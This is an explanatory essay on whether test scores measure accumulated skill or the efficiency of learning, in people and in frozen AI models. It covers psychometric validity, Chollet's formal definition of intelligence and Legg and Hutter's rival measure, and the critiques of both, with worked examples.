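# Skill-acquisition efficiency versus accumulated skill in the measurement of intelligence

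## What a test score can tell us about a person and about an AI model

*Accumulated skill* is what a person or system can already do when tested, regardless of how it gained the ability. *Skill-acquisition efficiency* is how much new skill a learner gains, for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, on tasks it was not prepared for. The AI researcher François Chollet built a formal definition of intelligence on this idea in 2019. A test score records accumulated skill, but universities and employers also use scores to predict how well people will learn, and a century of data supports that use. AI developers now give their models some of the same tests, and it is unclear how well the scores predict a model's ability to learn.

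A person and an AI model have each earned a perfect score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six proof problems for pre-university students. Pawel Kröger of East Germany did so in 1972, less than two weeks before turning 14, according to Wikipedia's *List of International Mathematical Olympiad participants*. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, scored 42 out of 42 on that year's problems, where 29 was enough for a gold medal. It worked without tools, and human experts gave full marks to the solution they graded for each problem.

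A 13-year-old has had only a few years of mathematics lessons, with many more ahead. Terence Tao won IMO gold at 13, left for Princeton at 17 and received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006, according to Fulbright Australia's *Professor Terence Tao FAA, FRS*. The IMO medal was a good sign mostly because of what Tao went on to learn. Claude Opus 5 had finished training before the contest began. Its training data was a large mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, running up to May 2026, and the numbers inside it that store the results of training no longer change.

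### Correlation and general mental ability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. Suppose five students score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an entrance test, and ten years later they have published 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5 papers. The average is 3 on both measures. To find the correlation, we multiply each student's difference from the average score by their difference from the average number of papers, then add the five products, which gives 5. The largest total that numbers with this spread could produce is 10, so the correlation is 5/10, or 0.5. The lowest scorer published more than two of the others, but on the whole higher scores went with more papers. The square of the correlation, here a quarter, is the share of the variation in output that a straight-line forecast from the scores accounts for.

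In psychology, a test's *predictive validity* is the correlation between its scores and the later outcome it is meant to forecast. This correlation describes a group, so Kröger's score can serve as a forecast only because other contestants' scores can be compared with their later careers. The correlation also doesn't show what caused the outcome. The high scorers in the example may have published more because they learned faster during their training, because they started ahead and stayed there, or because they went to schools that raised both their scores and their later output.

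People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists call what these performances share *general mental ability*, or *g*. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given cognitive test. But *g* is a statistical summary of correlations whose causes are poorly understood. Researchers derive it from differences among many people, so to give an AI model a value of *g*, they would need to compare it with a population of models or assume that it belongs to the human population.

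### Fluid and crystallized ability

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided adult ability into two kinds. *Fluid* ability is a general capacity "to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old" (quoted in Brown, 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*). *Crystallized* ability consists of long-established habits of judgement in a particular field. Fluid ability originally formed these habits, but they no longer require insight. Completing an unfamiliar pattern of shapes draws mainly on fluid ability, while defining a rare word draws mainly on crystallized ability.

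Brown concludes from letters of the period that Cattell adopted the idea from Donald Hebb and renamed it. Hebb had tested patients after brain surgery and seen how badly a single score could mislead. One patient, known as R.M., had surgery on his right temporal lobe at 22. At 30, he looked unimpaired on the standard intelligence test of the day. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests, but he scored below average on mazes and block puzzles and completely failed one of the non-language tests.

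Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, report that both kinds of ability grow through childhood, but that fluid ability starts to decline in young adulthood while crystallized ability holds steady or keeps growing. They also describe Cattell's *investment theory*, which holds that children use fluid ability to build crystallized ability. If the theory is right, a child's fluid score should predict how much the child will later know. Critics reply that fluid ability is very hard to separate statistically from *g*, and that crystallized ability then explains little more about how people differ. Most fluid tests also have time limits, so older adults may lose points merely for being slower.

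Fluid ability is close to skill-acquisition efficiency, but not the same. In a fluid test, a person solves new problems within minutes. The test does not measure how much that person improves over a year of practice, or how much practice the improvement takes.

### Aptitude and achievement tests

Achievement tests, such as a geometry final or a driving test, are supposed to show what someone has learned, while aptitude tests are supposed to show what someone could learn. Early testers assumed that aptitude tests measured an inborn capacity unaffected by schooling. In the 1920s some of them divided a child's "educational age" by the child's "mental age" to see whether the child was working up to capacity. By this measure, many children were "overachievers" who apparently performed above their own capacity, which even defenders of the method found hard to explain.

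Anastasi (1984), in *Aptitude and Achievement Tests*, traces this history and rejects the contrast between aptitude and achievement. By 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley had found that widely used intelligence tests and achievement batteries overlapped by about 90 percent. Anastasi argues that both measure *developed ability*, meaning they show what a person can do at the time but not why. The tests differ in degree, along a continuum. Someone writing a geometry exam knows quite precisely what the students have studied, while the author of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test could assume little beyond growing up in twentieth-century America. Some users want a record of current status, and others want a forecast of how someone will do in a course or an apprenticeship. An ordinary arithmetic test can serve both purposes, because it predicts success in algebra quite well. Anastasi quotes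 the educational researcher Robert Ebel, who held that aptitude for learning consists mainly of relevant knowledge a person already has.

So neither kind of test measures skill-acquisition efficiency directly. Users infer it by assuming that the people compared have had roughly similar chances to learn. If two children grew up on the same street and attended the same school, and one knows twice as many words, it is reasonable to guess that this child learns words faster. The guess becomes less reliable as their backgrounds diverge, and a language model's background is unlike any child's.

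### What it means to test a frozen model

A language model is a program that predicts text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions they adjust the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The model picks up knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or French grammar as a by-product of getting better at prediction. In *post-training*, developers adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's output, and tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. After release, the weights stay fixed, and the model is called a *frozen model*. Anthropic's published test results for Claude Opus 5 come, by default, from the final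 trained version of the model.

A frozen model can still use new information. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the *context window* as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, and compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's leading models at a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. If the window contains worked examples or corrections, the model's answers may improve, an effect researchers call *in-context learning*. The improvement ends with the conversation unless it is preserved by the *harness*, the software that feeds the model inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it may remember. A harness can save the model's notes to itself and insert them into the next conversation.

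A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In most benchmark runs, the model cannot learn between tasks. For the 2026 IMO, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four independent solutions to each of the six problems. All 24 attempts started from the same weights, whereas a child who wrote 24 olympiad solutions would probably be a somewhat better mathematician by the end.

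Claims about what benchmarks measure have become broader over time. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the creators of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, meant it to measure "knowledge acquired during pretraining". The creators of its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU as a measure of general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues think this is the same mistake as giving a model an IQ test and treating the score as its IQ. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may return a number even though the arm has no pulse.

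Their technical objection concerns *measurement invariance*. Let *X* be the answers to a test and *ξ* the trait that the test is meant to measure. The test is invariant across groups if

P(*X* | *ξ*, group) = P(*X* | *ξ*).

Measurement invariance means that, among test-takers with the same amount of the trait, knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't help predict their answers. If it fails, a person and a model with equal scores may have unequal amounts of the trait. Psychologists check for invariance by estimating how strongly each question depends on the trait in each group and comparing the estimates. Sühr and colleagues use a personality test as their example and find that invariance fails for language models. That result may not carry over to mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong whoever gives it. But it means that anyone who claims a mathematics score measures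 the same ability in a model as in people has to provide evidence for that claim.

### The argument

According to a University of Sydney article (2026), a student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, but an AI system's score measures only its performance on the exam. This is a blunt version of the view that test scores tell us less about AI than about people. A more careful version, about research, has four premises.

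1. Tests of human ability predict research success partly because they forecast how fast a person will learn over years of training.
2. A benchmark score of a frozen model shows the skill its training left in it, not how efficiently it learns.
3. A deployed model learns little from its own work.
4. Research calls for skills the researcher lacks at the start.

*Conclusion:* a model's score is therefore weaker evidence about its research capability than the same score is about a person's.

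The conclusion is comparative, so models could still be excellent researchers and benchmark scores could still be useful. Premises 2 and 3 are also independent. A model might learn quickly on the job even though this had not shown up on any benchmark, or its score might track learning ability that it cannot use within its harness.

Testing premise 1 requires following people from a test into their careers, as psychologists have done in a long-running study of mathematically gifted children. A correlation between early scores and later patents or papers is not enough, because the premise is about the reason for the correlation. Useful studies would also measure how fast people learned in between, or check whether the test still predicts success among people who knew the same amount when their training began. If the correlation disappeared in that comparison, a head start in knowledge would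 explain it as well as fast learning does.

Premise 2 calls for experiments in which the researchers control what a model has been taught. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes one such experiment. The experimenters trained models without the data that teach a particular skill, then restored the data and measured how much training the skill took. Models whose general training had reached a certain level needed 30 percent as many tokens as untrained models to acquire a chess skill, and 38 percent as many in a task on written chemical formulas. If benchmark scores rise with that general progress, a score may carry some information about learning efficiency. However, these models learned by changing their weights, which a frozen model cannot do.

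The natural way to test premise 3 is to let a frozen model work, keep its notes, and see whether it improves. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of several leading models. In the main chess condition, a model played 16 training games per round, then revised the notes, strategies and small programs it would use in the next round. The researchers scored it on separate games whose results it never saw. Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5 percent to about 73 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol gained roughly as much, rising from near zero to about 37 percent. Several other models' scores barely changed. Across three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol improved about five times as much as Claude Fable 5 per dollar spent on learning, although that ratio depends partly on what the companies charge.

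These results also bear on premise 2, since the two models' starting scores did little to predict how much each would gain. They pose a problem for a strong reading of premise 3, but chess is well suited to learning because every game ends in a clear result, and the models also received feedback on the quality of their moves. Few jobs offer clear results or feedback of that kind. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes a test in which AI systems repeatedly play a long, campaign-style board game, and reports little if any improvement from one playthrough to the next.

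Case histories of research projects could partly test premise 4 by showing what a researcher knew at the outset, what the project turned out to need, and whether the researcher closed the gap by learning or by finding a collaborator. A model that begins with graduate-level knowledge of most fields has less to learn than a new doctoral student does, so the premise could be true of people but only weakly true of models.

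The conclusion compares two correlations between test scores and later research, one for people and one for models, and the most direct evidence would be an estimate of each. Psychologists have long records for people. For models, someone would have to collect scores for many of them, measure the research each one later produced, and correlate the two. Models from one developer share much of their data and methods, so twenty of them might amount to far fewer independent cases. Premise 3, if true, adds a further complication. A person changes for years before their career, while a model that learns little will do research with much the same abilities it had when tested. A test that closely resembled research could then predict the model's work well without measuring learning.

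## A formal definition of intelligence as efficient learning

According to premise 2, a frozen model's score doesn't show how efficiently it learns. To judge that efficiency, we need to know how much the test-taker knew beforehand, how much it learned from practice, and how far the test went beyond that practice. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) combines these quantities in a formula. It defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, allowing for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of the paper, still uses this definition and adds that a system will have artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it can match the learning efficiency of humans.

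### Buying skill

Chollet objects to ordinary tests because developers can make a system good at almost any fixed task without making it intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

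The other way is to supply so much data that the system hardly needs to generalize. For example, a chess program could store positions with a good move for each and, in a new position, play the move stored for the most similar one. Its developers can make it play better by buying more data, but its way of learning never improves.

A score from either program measures how well it plays, but not how much of that skill came from knowledge and data its developers supplied. Chollet accepts the use of both, since people rely on them too, but proposes giving a system more credit for a skill if it started with less knowledge and practised less.

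### The learner and the program it writes

In Chollet's scheme, an *intelligent system* does the learning and a *skill program* performs the task. In each step of training, the intelligent system generates a skill program, the program responds to a situation from the task, and the task returns feedback such as a score. The intelligent system then updates itself and generates the next program. When training ends, it generates a final program, which runs on the test without further input from the intelligent system.

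Suppose a chess coach writes a booklet of instructions for a pupil who follows them exactly, and revises it after each practice game. The coach does not attend the tournament, so the result depends only on the final booklet. A quick coach might have needed ten practice games to write it and a slow one ten thousand, but if their booklets are identical, their pupils will play identically.

A test measures the skill of the program that performs the task, but Chollet reserves the word "intelligence" for the system that produces the program. It is harder to say which part of a language model corresponds to that system, because the trained model that takes the test can also learn from the text in its context window.

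### Counting information in bits

Chollet quantifies priors and experience using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The *algorithmic complexity* of a string of symbols *s*, written H(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it. The *relative* algorithmic complexity H(*s*₁ | *s*₂) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*₁ given *s*₂ as input. It is lower when *s*₂ contains more information about *s*₁.

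A skill program is also a string of symbols, so the same measure applies to it. For a given task and skill threshold, Sol is the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the test. Suppose Sol is 1,000 bits long.

*Priors* are the share of Sol that the learner has before practice begins:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | learner at the start)] / H(Sol)

If someone with full access to the learner's initial state would need only 900 more bits to write Sol, the learner started with 100 of the 1,000 bits, so its priors are 0.1. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so speaking fluent Portuguese doesn't raise a person's priors for chess.

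*Experience* is the relevant information that practice supplies. At each step *t*, the learner receives some data, consisting of a situation, its own response and the feedback. We ask how many bits of Sol were missing before the data arrived, and how many are missing once we add the data to what the learner has at that moment:

E = Σ_t [H(Sol | learner_t) − H(Sol | learner_t, data_t)] / H(Sol)

Data that the learner has already absorbed add nothing to the total, but an example the learner did not absorb the first time counts again when the learner next meets it. A learner who needs ten repetitions of a lesson therefore accumulates roughly ten times the experience of one who needs a single hearing, which is how the formula penalizes slow learning. If the steps add up to 300 bits, experience is 0.3.

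*Generalization difficulty* depends on how closely practice resembles the test. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that does as well as possible in the practice situations. Then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

If a child practises five sums before a test of long addition, the shortest program that gets those five right may be a list of the five answers. That list is nearly useless in the test, so generalization difficulty (GD) is close to 1. After a hundred thousand practice sums, a list of answers would be very long, and the shortest program is probably the rule for addition. The same rule solves the test, so GD is close to 0. Chollet's verbal description defines GD as the part of the solution that TrainSol explains, but his formula measures the part TrainSol leaves unexplained. The formula is the version to follow because it gives a higher number when the test is further from practice.

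### The formula and a worked example

Chollet gives two versions of the full formula. The *optimal case* concerns how efficiently a system reaches the highest skill it is capable of, and the *sufficient case* how efficiently it reaches a level that the tester has chosen. The sufficient case is

I = Avg_T [ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C (P_C · GD / (P + E))].

The P in the denominator stands for priors, while P_C is the probability of a *curriculum* C, a particular course of practice. The sum covers every curriculum that would bring the system up to θ_T, the threshold for task T, so practice that falls short of the threshold adds nothing to the sum. ω_T is the value the tester places on task T, and Avg_T averages over all the tasks in the chosen scope.

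The core of the formula is the fraction GD / (P + E), which compares how far a learner had to generalize with how much information it had to work from. For example, suppose two systems, A and B, reach the same skill on the same task, and both gain experience of 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, the task value, the threshold and the probability of the curriculum are all 1. A starts with priors of 0.1 and faces a difficulty of 0.6. B starts with priors of 0.6 and faces a difficulty of 0.2, because its practice was more like the test.

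A: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5

B: 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.22

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two systems equally, but Chollet's formula gives A nearly seven times B's score. B's larger priors account for only part of the gap. With A's priors and everything else unchanged, B would have scored 0.5.

If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, A received only 400 bits of information about it. A can still pass the test, because longer programs may also reach the threshold and A needs to find only one of them.

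The example also shows why gaining skill through more data scores poorly under this measure. Extra practice data usually raise E, and if they resemble the test they also lower GD. Both changes reduce the score. The formula counts only information, not computing power, so a system that takes a century to learn from ten examples can outscore one that needs eleven and finishes in a second. Chollet acknowledges that a tester might also want to account for time, computation, energy or risk.

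### Universal intelligence

The best-known rival formula, from Legg and Hutter, measures performance without adjusting for what produced it. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

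The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and it is never more than 1. K is algorithmic complexity, which was written earlier with a different letter. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

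Deep Blue would score low under Chollet's formula because its engineers supplied so much of the solution. It also scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure, but because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. By that measure, a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would be more intelligent than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

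Learning matters in Legg and Hutter's measure because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and may lose reward while it finds out. But an agent that already had all the answers would lose nothing. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a table worked across a wide range of environments, they would not care how inefficient it was. Chollet's formula would count nearly everything in the table against the machine's score.

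Elsewhere in the same paper, Legg and Hutter come close to Chollet's position. When they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, they remark that being able to handle a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, although their formula doesn't separate the two.

### Nobody can compute the score

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity for every string, so nobody can compute either measure exactly. In the column *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) argues that Chollet's measure has a deeper problem, because no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H, however large that distance is.

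Gurevich also shows that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore. But generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding constants to the numerator and denominator can change it greatly. Suppose that in one language the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, so the difficulty is 0.01, which is nearly trivial. In another language, both complexities might be a million bits larger. The difficulty would then be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1, the maximum, even though the task and the practice are the same.

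Testers could agree on one language with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle. Legg and Hutter defend uncomputable definitions more generally by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter would keep the ideal definition and look for better tests. They suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by complexity. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to turn the definition into a practical test.

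Gurevich doubts that Chollet's formula needs algorithmic information theory at all, and suggests treating the theory as motivation. Researchers can't calculate P for a person or a language model, but they can give two learners the same starting knowledge and the same practice and see which one learns more. They can also remove a piece of relevant knowledge and measure how much extra practice a learner then needs. Researchers took this second approach when they withheld chess data from language models and then restored it. Such comparisons can rank learners on a given task, but they don't produce a score that can be compared across tasks.

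### Someone has to choose the tasks

A tester who uses Chollet's formula must decide which tasks are in scope and how much each is worth. A tester who values chess may rank two systems in the opposite order from one who values cooking. Chollet accepts this and recommends a human scope because, he argues, human intelligence is specialised and the only standard we know how to use. Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that this makes the definition human-centred, a serious fault if the aim is to compare humans with machines on neutral terms.

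Legg and Hutter tried to avoid the choice by including every computable environment and weighting them by complexity. But an environment's complexity depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer whose programming language is used to describe it. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents, provided the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that without some such restriction, an agent's score can depend entirely on the machine.

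Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it receives the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it receives nothing. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent could. They regard machines built for such purposes as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

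Other critics object to the weighting itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it performs in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

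So even a scope that looks neutral depends on a judgement about what matters, which enters through the choice of reference machine, where it is harder to see. Chollet's formula at least makes the task values explicit, so others can dispute them.

These choices can decide whether a system counts as intelligent. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that measure performance, not under those that measure skill acquisition or those modelled on psychological tests. Aguilera Briones argues that these definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about what the systems can do won't bring them into agreement. For measuring research capability, the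 sensible scope would be what researchers have to learn, such as a new experimental method or an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

### What people bring to a new task

A comparison between people and machines also requires an account of human priors, many of which came from evolution. Chollet's answer is to use *Core Knowledge*, a theory from developmental psychology about what humans are born with or quickly acquire after birth. Psychologists who hold the theory describe four basic systems of knowledge and possibly a fifth:

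- *Objects:* the world contains separate things that hold together as they move.
- *Agents:* some of these things act in pursuit of goals.
- *Number:* collections can be larger or smaller, and small ones can be counted.
- *Space:* things have shapes, distances and positions relative to one another.
- *Social partners:* the possible fifth system, which concerns the people we deal with.

Chollet wants a test to assume only an explicit list of such priors, so that developers can give a machine the same starting point as a person. The formula then counts the relevant information a learner starts with, however long it took to evolve, so the long history of evolution poses no special difficulty. Making the list complete is difficult. Adults have also learned a great deal since infancy, which they can't set aside during a test.

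In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this background knowledge helps players. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they made versions that looked different but had the same underlying structure, rewards and shortest route. They recruited 120 new players online for each version and did not explain the goal to them.

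| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders looked normal but needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading appearances, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
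| Empty space was disguised and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks were hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues were hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and so many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty. Several players reported that they could finish only by memorising the game. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the average to only about 3 minutes.

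Players of the hardest version took about eleven times as long as players of the original, though they were presumably no slower at learning. Judged by time alone, they would seem far less intelligent. In Chollet's formula, hiding the cues lowers P and the extra practice raises E, so the two changes at least partly offset each other.

The same correction matters when comparing people with machines. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions to finish, while a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, needed about 4 million, more than 1,300 times as many. When Dubey and colleagues replaced the familiar images, people needed about 6,500 actions and the agent still needed about 4 million, which cut the ratio by more than half, to roughly 600 to 1. People still had plenty of other knowledge, including how games usually work, so the remaining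 gap doesn't isolate learning ability either.

The agent had priors too. It performed as well as before when the researchers disguised objects or empty space, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers suspect that its neural network was of a type built to treat things that look similar as similar.

Dubey and colleagues noticed that the most important cues were ones infants learn to use early. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly and reliably only at around 18 to 24 months. This fits Chollet's choice of Core Knowledge as a baseline. However, the ranking is rough and comes from one game, and the two single-cue versions that slowed players most were added to versions that already had other changes.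 For example, hiding the blocks among decoys added 3.4 minutes to a version that already took 4.3.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a last game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much as they did. Chollet's formula has no negative term for a false assumption, so the assumption would show up only in the extra experience a learner needed to overcome it.

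### Systems that start out competent

A system that has the whole solution before practice begins has priors of 1. Generalization difficulty can't exceed 1, so with the other terms set to 1 as before, the system's score can't exceed 1, however well it performs. If its practice closely resembles the test, the score will be near zero. This may seem perverse, since someone choosing a surgeon wants one who already knows how to operate.

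*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) proposes a definition that requires competence but not learning. A system is intelligent about a concept if, given examples of it, the system can produce further examples that a chosen set of judges can't tell from the originals, within some tolerance. By this definition, a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness that consistently answers a certain kind of problem correctly is intelligent in that domain, even though it cannot learn. Ng also cites pigeons that learned to classify images of breast tissue as cancerous or benign, with up to 95 percent accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. For Ng, the pigeons' intelligence about these images depends on how well they classify them, while Chollet would also consider the training they needed to reach that accuracy.

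The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" should mean. Ng treats learning efficiency as a separate and crucial dimension of intelligence, and accepts that a system can have either one without the other. Chollet reserves the word for learning because otherwise we would have to credit a system with the intelligence of whoever prepared it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) makes a similar case with animals. Natural selection has given many of them elaborate skills, but a spider that spins an excellent web can still be poor at learning anything else. A definition that subtracts built-in skill avoids mistaking such instincts for signs of general intelligence.

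Chen applies the objection to people as well as machines. Studies find that children are better at learning than adults, so if intelligence is learning efficiency, people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen considers this plainly wrong. But psychologists already say something similar about fluid ability, which declines from young adulthood on. The result also depends on the scope of tasks, since a child who learns a language faster than an adult may not learn accounting faster.

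Chen also worries that AI systems would score far higher than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. But the formula measures information rather than speed, so hundreds of thousands of relevant, non-redundant data points would count heavily against the learner. Chen describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing resources, yet the formula penalises the use of data, and Chollet proposed it because unlimited data make skill a poor guide to intelligence.

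Chen's objection that a single figure for learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning is harder to dismiss. Suppose student A learns quickly at first and slows down after mastering 90 percent of a subject, while student B starts slowly but is faster over the last 10 percent. Chollet's formula doesn't assume a constant rate, since it counts the total experience needed to reach a threshold, but its ranking of the two students can change with the threshold. A may rank higher at 85 percent, and B at 99 percent. Research often rewards the last few percent, so a test that stops at basic competence could favour the wrong student.

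Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed a rival concept called educability, about Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that any such model has to identify the real-world phenomenon it captures, and doubted that any model could match everything people mean by intelligence. The argument about research holds without such a match if people or systems that learn efficiently go on to do better research than equally skilled ones that learn slowly, but we can't tell from the formula whether they do.

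## Cases where skill and learning ability come apart

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula, but a graph can show how a test can rank two learners in the wrong order. A *learning curve* plots performance against practice. It has a *starting level*, a *slope* (how much performance rises per hour of practice) and a *ceiling*, above which more practice brings no improvement. A test on a single day gives one point on the curve, and curves with very different slopes can pass through the same point.

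### Starting level, slope and ceiling

Suppose A and B begin the same job, and their employer scores their work on a scale with no upper limit. A starts at 80 points and gains 1 point for every ten hours of practice. B starts at 40 and gains 5. After *t* hours, their scores are

A = 80 + 0.1*t*

B = 40 + 0.5*t*

| Hours of practice | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 85 | 65 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |
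| 200 | 100 | 140 |

On the first day A looks twice as good as B, and A would still score higher on a test after 50 hours. If a project needs the highest possible skill at hour 200, the employer should choose B. If the score represents output per hour and the employer cares about total output, A's early lead matters more, because B's total doesn't catch up until hour 200, when both have averaged 90 points.

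Real learning curves eventually flatten. If B's flattens at 85, B reaches that score after 90 hours, when A is at 89, and never overtakes A. The test can also limit scores. If its maximum is 100, B reaches it after 120 hours and A after 200, and from then on their scores can't be used to distinguish them.

To measure a slope, the employer needs at least two tests, spaced far enough apart. After 20 hours, A has gained 2 points and B has gained 10. If chance typically moves each score by 5 points, A will appear to have gained more than B about one time in five. After 100 hours the gains are 10 and 50, and that mistake is very unlikely.

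### Stored answers and long practice

A system can also be highly skilled but unable to learn. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a hypothetical machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers list every exchange that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Block argues that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers' own.

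If a lookup machine makes a pun, Block argues, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it. He compares the machine to a player who faces two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Block rejects the objection that the same is true of any machine people build. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, he argues, its later solutions would be its own, just as our ideas are our own even though our parents raised us.

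Block suspects that the machine lacks a "richness" of processing that may involve learning, but doesn't claim to know exactly what is missing. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. So the example shows that skill is possible without learning, but it doesn't establish that intelligence requires learning.

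The machine would even pass a short test of learning, although its store of conversations does not change during the test. If a person explains an invented word in the fifth line and asks in the fiftieth for a sentence using it, some of the stored conversations will contain a correct answer.

Only the size of the store rules this out in practice. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumes that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A real program must generalize to some extent to handle conversations nobody foresaw.

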